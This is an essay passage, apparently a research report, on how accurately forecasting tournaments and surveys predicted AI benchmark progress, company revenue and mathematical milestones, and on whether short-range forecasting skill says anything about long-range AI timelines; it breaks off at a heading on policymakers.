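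Organisers could test for such a bias by giving models from several companies the same prompt and the same questions about each company's next benchmark score, revenue or risk rating. If OpenAI's models consistently gave higher forecasts for OpenAI than equally accurate models from other companies did, and those forecasts proved too high, the organisers could correct for the bias or leave those forecasts out. Metaculus is well placed to try this, because in the spring it ran 65 bots that differed mainly in their underlying model. A careful test would need many questions about each company. Until someone has done one, it would be sensible to publish combined forecasts about a company both with and without that company's own models.

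## How accurate have forecasts of AI milestones been?

Forecasters have usually expected too little progress on AI benchmarks. They made their largest errors in 2021 and 2022. A self-selected group forecast 2025 much more accurately, but most of the 2026 forecasts that can already be checked look too low again. On other quantities, forecasters erred in both directions. For example, they underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated public concern about AI.

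### The first results, 2022 and 2023

The early results are now dated, because AI systems have long scored close to the maximum on the main benchmarks involved. In Jacob Steinhardt's contest, which opened in August 2021, forecasters on Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. MATH and MMLU tested language models. Something Something v2 tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tested whether it could still classify pictures altered to fool it.

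| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. It then rose by 43 points, of which the crowd had predicted about 6. The crowd's forecast for 2025 was just over 50%, which surprised Steinhardt because it seemed too high, but AI roughly reached that level three years early. The results on MATH and MMLU were far out in the tails of the crowd's forecasts. The other two results were nearer the edges than the middle, but forecasters had considered them possible.

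Steinhardt thought that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. At least one person had told his research group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But no one had collected researchers' forecasts in advance, so in July 2022 Steinhardt published his own for the following June. His forecasts turned out well, with the 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, falling at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

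Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH that year but again gave almost no probability to the MMLU result. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% was too low, because combining two existing systems would probably give 74.2%. He ranked Metaculus's crowd and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind's forecasters.

Steinhardt's ranking is weak evidence because it covers only two benchmarks and includes his own forecasts. The XPT had not asked about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus expected for that year in August 2023. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. Both groups looked too cautious compared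 with Metaculus, but this comparison does not test them against the actual 2024 scores.

The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus covered much more than benchmarks. Prieto checked where each of the 69 results available by June 2023 fell within the crowd's final forecast. Overall, the results were spread evenly, as they would be if the crowd had no bias. But the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers on various AI topics. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' market value, though this could have been chance.

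Some of these measures have little to do with AI progress. One set of questions covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on conference deadlines. The overestimates therefore don't show that forecasters expected too much of AI itself.

The crowd's average logarithmic score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. A uniform forecast, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely, scores zero. If the scores use natural logarithms, the crowd typically gave the true answer about twice the probability density that a uniform forecast would (e^0.701 = 2.0), compared with almost nine times across the site (e^2.17 = 8.8). Around 30% of the forecasts scored worse than a uniform forecast.

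Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less careful work. They may also have had narrower ranges, which would make a blind guess harder to beat because fewer of the possible values would be absurd. Forecasts were better in an earlier series of AI questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, in which a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on 11 numeric questions. Prieto also found no sign that forecasts looking about two years ahead were worse than those looking less than one year ahead.

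### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The XPT's 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

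| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. But the olympiad result makes the superforecasters look worse than they deserve, because it came from a question on which forecasters had to predict the year AI would win gold. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for doubting that AI would win that year.

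Questions that resolve yes early distort unfinished leaderboards in the same way. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows the effect in Metaculus data on 2,018 yes-or-no questions. Only 35 of them were due to resolve after the researchers collected the data, but including those 35 visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasters appeared.

Without the olympiad, the superforecasters' average rises to 12% and the experts' to 30%. The benchmark questions had fixed dates, so this bias can't explain those errors.

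Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better forecasts on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about the technology they work on,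 as well as their knowledge of it.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both formulas, but the no-change formula would have forecast scores on the MATH benchmark very poorly.

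### The forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 421 participants, and all five of its benchmark questions resolved. For each benchmark, the last column of the table gives the rise predicted by the median forecast as a share of the actual rise, both measured from the score when the survey opened.

| Benchmark | Score at opening | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
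| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

The equivalent share for MATH in 2022 was 13%. On all five benchmarks, the median forecast for 2025 was also more accurate than assuming no change, even if the starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3's results.

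The overall FrontierMath forecast was close to the result because the errors of two groups nearly cancelled out. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the result, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters guessed too high because they reasoned that scores quickly reach the maximum once they start rising steeply. On Cybench, several noted that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend.

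Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 valid ranges did, which is close to perfect calibration. The share varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Since everyone was forecasting the same five numbers, these results are much weaker evidence of calibration than forecasts on 684 separate questions would be. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

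The survey's largest error was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The organisers contributed to the error by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. The outdated starting figure explains roughly two fifths of the error. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, when many participants wrote that they expected it to double or triple.

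By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. A forecast of no change would have been much closer.

Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings had mixed results. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened. The average Brier score on these three questions, counting one squared error each, was 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. These results provide no evidence that the forecasters had skill, though three questions are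 far too few to show that they had none.

Many forecasters doubted that OpenAI's rating for weapons risk would rise because they thought AI could not invent a truly new threat. But OpenAI's criteria also allowed a high rating if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and forecasters underestimated how soon that would happen. Specialists made a similar mistake in a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported in July 2025. Most of the experts had said AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

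### The forecasts for 2026 so far

AI Digest's 2026 survey resolves at the end of the year, but figures are already available for some of the quantities it covers. Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for several of these in January. The table shows her 20th to 80th percentile ranges.

| Quantity | Value in January | Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon at 50% success | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours (15 to 40) | About a working week |
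| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 |
| Hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad | AI had failed the 2025 one | About 80% likely that AI solves it | Solved |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion ($60 billion to $300 billion) | Due after December |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% (1% to 7%) | Due after December |

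METR's latest figure is at the top of Cotra's range if a working week is 40 hours. She had started from a long-run trend that pointed to a little under 20 hours, then raised her estimate slightly because recent progress might be faster. By early March, she had raised it to more than 100 hours. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Her second guess may prove too high, though METR may not be able to measure a figure that large.

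The index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra's forecast of 169 almost exactly matched the trend. By November it had risen 20 points, although changes to Epoch AI's method may account for a few of them. Cotra had also been fairly sure that by the end of the year AI would not be able to write, from scratch, a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal. That forecast was wrong, as AI has since solved a famous open problem.

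Like Cotra, the AI Futures Project was surprised, though it is known for expecting rapid progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than the group had expected over the previous three to five months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews the first part of the year. It starts with explosive growth in AI revenue, but also lists ways in which progress was less dramatic, including that AI still struggled to run a business.

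A Manifold market on the survey's question about how quickly METR's time horizon doubles had a median between 3.5 and 4 months when 63 people had traded on it. The latest reported doubling time is 3.6 months, so the traders may have done well, but the official answer will depend on METR's data as of 31 December.

LEAP's panellists were more cautious about the time horizon at 80% success. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

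The 80% horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by 31 December. If it instead doubled every 89 days, the rate METR found in January for 50% horizons, it would reach nearly 11 hours by then. If the best models now have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and their 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon is already about 7 to 10 hours. All three medians will almost certainly turn out too low, and extending the recent trend would have been more accurate.

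LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming benchmark. In late 2025 their median forecast for the best score in 2026 was 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. The gap was about three problems, because the set contained only 15, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

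### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Only one had been solved when LEAP began in 2025, and it was solved without AI. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040.

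AI took about a year. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers, came out the same month and was also made with AI.

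An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the LEAP forecast was not absurd. The speed was more surprising, because the chance would have been about 4% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2030. Solving two such problems within three months was even less likely, unless forecasters thought that an AI able to solve one would soon solve another.

The LEAP question officially remains open. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published in a suitable journal, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that he noticed this rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's forecasts,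 largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

Mayland will probably get an excellent score for the 2% forecast, even though AI produced the proofs well before the end of 2027. A policymaker who read the forecast as the chance that AI would do such mathematics by then would have been badly misled. The 2030 question could resolve either way. A proof published in 2027 could win recognition in 2029, but the Clay Institute took seven years to confirm that the only earlier solution had met its conditions.

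The panel's forecast is a little less surprising after allowing for the two-year wait. Panellists who took the rule into account would have been estimating the chance of publication by the end of 2028, so 20% would imply about a 7% chance each year, not 4%. Nobody knows how many panellists took it into account.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a stricter question, which requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Only 17 people had forecast, so these figures are a poor measure of what informed people believed.

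### Which quantities forecasters underestimate

Forecasters most clearly underestimated progress on benchmarks for language models. Their forecasts were too low in Steinhardt's contest, the Metaculus tournament, the XPT and LEAP, and were more than ten points too low on two of AI Digest's five benchmarks. Progress was slower than expected on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measured how reliable a system is when someone is trying to fool it. Performance on that benchmark did not benefit from larger language models in the same way.

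Forecasts of AI's "real-world impact" have erred in different directions because the category is so broad. Prieto's 2023 results fitted the idea that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. The low figure for public concern in 2025 also fits this idea, but revenue does not. Epoch AI notes that AI Digest's participants probably expected faster progress than almost anyone, and even they forecast only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned.

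Prediction markets seem to have the opposite bias on technology in general. The million contracts analyzed in *The knowability of the future* were well calibrated overall. But traders overestimated the chances of events in technology and military conflicts and underestimated them in elections, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) in the Hebrew-language *Study from Tel Aviv University*.

These findings need not conflict. Many technology contracts ask whether a company will launch something by a certain date, and companies are often late. Traders could overestimate how many launches will happen on time and still underestimate how capable the released models will be. The study's category also covers far more than AI. It would be a mistake to raise every AI forecast on the grounds that people underestimate AI progress, because doing so may improve forecasts of benchmark scores but could make forecasts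 of launch dates worse.

### Has the bias shrunk?

The median forecast predicted 13% of the actual rise in scores on MATH in 2022, and an average of 90% of the actual rise across AI Digest's five benchmarks in 2025. This difference could mean that forecasters had learnt from their mistakes.

However, the AI Digest survey and the 2021 forecasts involved different people. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of its participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI. Such a group might also have made more accurate forecasts in 2021. Within the survey, participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

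Cotra's record is more informative because it follows one person. She overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath for the end of 2025, then underestimated both METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index for the end of 2026. She used much the same method each time, starting from the trend and adjusting it a little. Her errors changed direction because progress in 2026 was faster than the trend.

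Extending the trend in Epoch AI's index in a straight line would also have underestimated progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes an early version of the index, found that a forecast made this way in September 2024 would have been slightly too low. Extending the trend from January 2026 also gave a forecast that was too low. This method works well while progress is steady but underestimates progress when it speeds up.

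This suggests two separate sources of error. In 2022 forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH, partly because the benchmark was new and had almost no past results to extrapolate from. That error has become rarer now that many benchmarks have years of data, but it has not disappeared. LEAP's panellists could see that METR's time horizon had recently been growing fast, yet they forecast much slower growth. The other source is acceleration, which past data can't reveal in advance, and there is no sign that forecasters have become better at predicting it.

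### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the best evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do. Its experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability as its superforecasters to the outcomes that occurred. Steinhardt's ranking for 2023 also favors experts, but it isn't independent evidence because it partly uses the same XPT forecasts.

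By 2025 the forecasts of superforecasters and experts had become very similar. Their medians differed by 0.1 percentage points on the Millennium Prize question for 2030 and by six minutes on METR's time horizon. Where the groups disagreed in LEAP's survey on AI research, the experts tended to expect more progress. But in spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. If the best models are already at 7 to 10 hours, the superforecasters will have been closer.

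Superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench earlier than any other group did, with a median date of 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute considers its July 2026 results more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead, so it is unclear whether AI has beaten superforecasters yet, but 2028 now looks too late.

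One explanation is that superforecasters learnt from their errors on AI after 2022. Another is that LEAP's experts are a different mix of people, since LEAP recruited economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. The data can't separate these explanations. The XPT result is a poor reason for a tournament organiser today to prefer either experts or superforecasters.

### How many surprises were there?

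Most of the underestimates of benchmark progress have the same few causes, so each one should not be counted as new evidence of bias. Google's Minerva produced the 2022 result on MATH. In 2023, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of it set the record on MATH. Later results came from models trained to reason at length, such as o3.

The four AI results in the XPT show how much this matters. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been for unrelated events, the chance of all four happening would have been

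0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003,

or about one in 32,000. That would be overwhelming evidence that they misunderstood AI. But suppose all four depended entirely on whether language models improved quickly, so that any world with an olympiad gold would also have had the three high scores. Then the chance of all four would have been the smallest of them, 2.3%, or about one in 43. For the experts, the chance is one in 500 if the events were unrelated and 8.6% if they were completely linked.

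The comparison between the groups changes just as much. Under the first assumption, the experts gave the full set of results 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Under the second, they gave it less than four times as much. The truth is somewhere between the two assumptions, probably nearer the second, because all four questions tested language models on mathematics or text. A ratio of four is notable, but a forecaster could gain about as much on a single question by saying 40% instead of 10%.

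The 2026 results have the same weakness, because METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's index, the olympiad and the Navier–Stokes proof all reflect how good the best models became at long pieces of reasoning. They are strong evidence that 2026 was a fast year, but much weaker evidence that forecasts will be too low in 2027, since a slowdown would make the same forecasters too high on all such questions at once.

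## Does accuracy on near-term milestones show who is right about the long term?

Nobody has yet shown that it does. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, three researchers gave median estimates of when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra 13 and Ege Erdil 40, although each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Cotra later came third out of 421 people in AI Digest's 2025 survey. For that result to be a reason to prefer 13 years to 4 or 40, three things have to be true:

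1. Skill is stable, so people who forecast one set of AI milestones well will also do well on the next.
2. Skill carries over from short forecast horizons to long ones.
3. Rival views about the long term predict different results in the near term. If they don't, people on every side will earn similar scores.

### Is the skill stable?

Outside AI, there is good evidence that forecasting skill is stable. In the IARPA tournament, accuracy on about 15 questions helped predict accuracy on the next 170 or so. But Aldous points out that anyone who promotes the top performers assumes they did well through ability, not luck. In a tournament of 100 questions where the true probability is always 50%, someone who answers 40% or 60% at random still has about a 15% chance of beating a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A survey with 11 questions, several of them closely related, leaves much more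 room for luck.

### From one year to twenty-five

People who think long-range forecasting is possible tend to cite a few old predictions that came true, while sceptics cite a few that failed badly. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that better evidence is scarce because a proper experiment would take at least ten years.

One study has scored forecasts made decades earlier. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups judged how likely countries such as Pakistan and Iran were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to find out whether anyone could forecast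 anything that far ahead.

The table shows how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures come from the researchers' follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
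| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists kept their advantage in forecasts about nuclear weapons for 25 years, but they had no clear advantage in forecasts about borders, where accuracy also fell faster. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that this is because the spread of nuclear weapons has more regular causes. A country needs particular technology and a strong motive to build a nuclear weapon, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. AI may resemble both, because investment and computing power have followed fairly regular trends, but it is harder to see a pattern in how companies and governments will respond to more capable systems.

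The study only weakly supports trusting the winners of short-range tournaments. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and only Pakistan did so within five years of a forecast, so the 0.98 figure depends on one country. The researchers also compared specialists with generalists, but did not report whether the individuals who did best at 5 years also did best at 25, which an organiser would need to know.

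Average Brier scores also got worse at longer horizons, but partly because more of the events had happened by then. Of the 42 nuclear questions, one had come true after 5 years and five had after 25. A forecaster who knew those rates and gave every country the same probability would have seen their score worsen from 0.02 to 0.10 without becoming less skilled.

For AI, the evidence covers only a couple of years. Prieto found that the Metaculus crowd did no worse at longer horizons, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect of horizon was −0.002 to 0.002 in logarithmic score per unit of time. If that unit was a day, the score could have risen or fallen by about 0.7 with each extra year of horizon, which is as large as the crowd's average score. The result is therefore compatible with a steep decline in accuracy as well as with no decline.

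Research from the New York Fed, covered in Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), found that professional forecasters are fairly accurate about the economy in the near term but overconfident about conditions a year or two away.

Long-range questions also require forecasters to work out how risk adds up over many years, which short-range questions don't test. An event with a 3% chance of happening each year has a 53% chance of happening within 25 years (1 − 0.97²⁵). Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up, so someone could be right about next year and badly wrong about 2050.

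### The XPT's missing correlation

The XPT's organisers tested whether more accurate forecasters held different views about existential risk. They divided the 169 participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared each quarter's median estimates of various risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

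This tested whether forecasters who were accurate on short-range questions leaned towards high or low estimates of risk, and found no lean in either direction. Giving them extra weight would have made little difference to the group's overall estimates. The test could not show whether short-range skill carries over to forecasts for 2100, because nobody knows yet which of those forecasts are right.

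The XPT could have missed a modest relationship between accuracy and beliefs about risk. A study of 169 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, but luck in the accuracy scores makes any correlation look smaller than it is. If only a quarter of the variance in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which the XPT would have had only an even chance of detecting.

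The main problem was the small number of questions, which more participants would not have solved. Everyone faced the same 38 outcomes, and the AI results among them had largely the same cause. If language models had stalled in 2023, a different set of people would have been in the top quarter. The overall score could also hide a real link between accuracy on AI and views about AI risk, because forecasters erred in opposite directions on different subjects. Someone optimistic about technology in general would have gained points on AI and lost them on hydrogen and carbon capture. Checking the AI questions separately would avoid this, but there were too few of them to show much.

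### Short timelines against longer ones

AI Digest's 2025 survey allows a more direct comparison, because its participants also said when they expected human-level AI. Epoch AI compared participants' scores on the five benchmark questions, with higher scores being better. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. The gap was tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant.

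The two groups were fairly similar to begin with. About half of the participants chose 2030 or earlier, and 90% chose 2040 or earlier, so roughly four fifths of the "later" group expected human-level AI within about 15 years. Very few participants held a view like Erdil's.

Including more sceptics might not have produced a clearer result, because people like Eli Lifland and Erdil can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about how much work remains once the scores are high. Suppose both predict that a benchmark score will pass 90% next year, but Lifland expects 5 more years of work after that and Erdil expects 30. If the score does pass 90%, both will have been right about the benchmark and will still disagree by 25 years about the remaining work.

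In July 2025, some of the best-known writers on each side tried to find a near-term question that would divide them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen had helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI transforms the world within years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects changes on the scale of electricity or the internet, spread over decades. The five writers' joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes a two-day workshop where members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

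Both sides think AI might match or beat expert humans on nearly all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmarks are poor measures of the jobs they are meant to represent, and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three accept that benchmark scores differ from usefulness, but think the gap is smaller.

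Both sides also agreed that AI would probably not be able to make scientific discoveries independently by early 2029. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 suggest that this forecast was too cautious, but because both sides made it, this evidence doesn't favour either of them.

Similarly, the XPT participants who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

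### How much weak evidence adds up to

Many slightly informative milestones could perhaps make up for the lack of a decisive one. Suppose each result is 1.05 times as likely under one view of the long term as under its rival. Twenty independent results that all point the same way would favour that view by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 to 1. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give the favoured one a probability of 73%.

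But benchmark results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, twenty results carry about as much information as three independent ones, by the formula used earlier for related questions. The ratio is then about 1.05³, or 1.16 to 1, and the 73% falls to 54%.

Even 1.16 to 1 is optimistic, because some results will favour the other view. Suppose one view gives every milestone a 63% chance and the other gives it 60%. Each milestone that AI reaches favours the first view by 1.05 to 1, but each one it misses favours the second by 0.40/0.37, or 1.08 to 1. If the first view is correct, AI will still miss about 37% of the milestones, so after 20 independent questions the ratio will typically be only 1.04 to 1 in that view's favour. Reaching 2.7 to 1 would typically take about 500 questions.

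If the two views instead implied chances of 80% and 40% for each milestone, three independent questions would typically be enough. Organizers of a tournament meant to test long-range views should therefore spend most of their effort finding a few questions on which those views imply very different probabilities.

### Weighting forecasters by their records

The simplest credibility weight gives people with better short-range accuracy more influence on the combined long-range forecast. Suppose an accurate forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a less accurate one gives 20%. Their unweighted average is 10.5%. If the first forecaster gets double weight for their record, the average falls to 7.3%. Sarma and colleagues want tournaments to supply these records, but nobody has measured how much extra weight accuracy on one-year forecasts should earn in a 75-year forecast.

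In the XPT, individual participants failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends. Weighting forecasts strictly by past accuracy would give that formula at least as much influence as the human forecasters, even though it does not forecast what happens after AI automates AI research. Someone could also earn a high weight by using the same formula, which would be no reason to place more trust in their views on 2100.

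Forecasters also change their long-term views. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median dates for AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time they wrote the article with Kapoor and Narayanan, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Readers may trust a forecaster's current view because of a record the forecaster earned while holding a different one, so organisers would need to save the long-range forecasts made alongside the short-range ones.

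An alternative is to test schools of thought instead of individuals. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools negotiate "reputational bets", agreeing in advance on which results should change their minds and by how much. A public scorecard would then record whether each side changed its views as agreed. The schools would have to find something to bet on, but this would make it harder for them to explain away results, and it doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting skill carrying over to longer horizons.

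The two camps in the *Asterisk* article disagree about the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, so organisers could ask about that gap directly. For example, they could pair a question about a software benchmark with one about how much software work companies let AI do without human review. Lifland and Erdil might agree on the first question but not the second.

Early milestones may not test the deepest disagreement. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to limit the acceleration. They accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself in this way. But both sides expect only moderate effects while people still do part of the research, so the result that would best distinguish their views might arrive too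 late to serve as a warning.

### What 2030 and LEAP could add

The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It includes questions on US spending on computing research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and software's share of the US economy. These measures are closer to what the two camps disagree about than benchmarks are.

Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1. Both groups considered it far more likely that he will not, but that result would barely distinguish between them, favouring the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

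The 2030 results will also allow the Forecasting Research Institute to compare the same people's accuracy at about two years and at about eight. This would be the first good test on AI of whether skill carries over to a longer horizon. A positive result could be misleading, however. If AI keeps advancing quickly, people who gave high forecasts for everything will do well at both horizons, even if they had no skill at telling which developments would come first. Comparing forecasters who expected similar overall progress would help to show how much of their accuracy came from skill rather than optimism about AI progress.

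LEAP can provide some evidence sooner, because it questions the same panel repeatedly. Its organisers could check whether the panellists who did best on questions resolving in 2026 also do best on those resolving in 2027 and 2028. They could also look at how panellists revise their AGI dates after a surprise. If the rest of the panel keeps moving towards the dates that the most accurate members gave a year earlier, that would be a modest reason to give those members' forecasts more weight, though the whole panel could be moving in the wrong direction. LEAP is due to end in 2028, so someone would have to keep in touch with the panellists until 2035 to run a ten-year test.

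## What can policymakers do with these forecasts?

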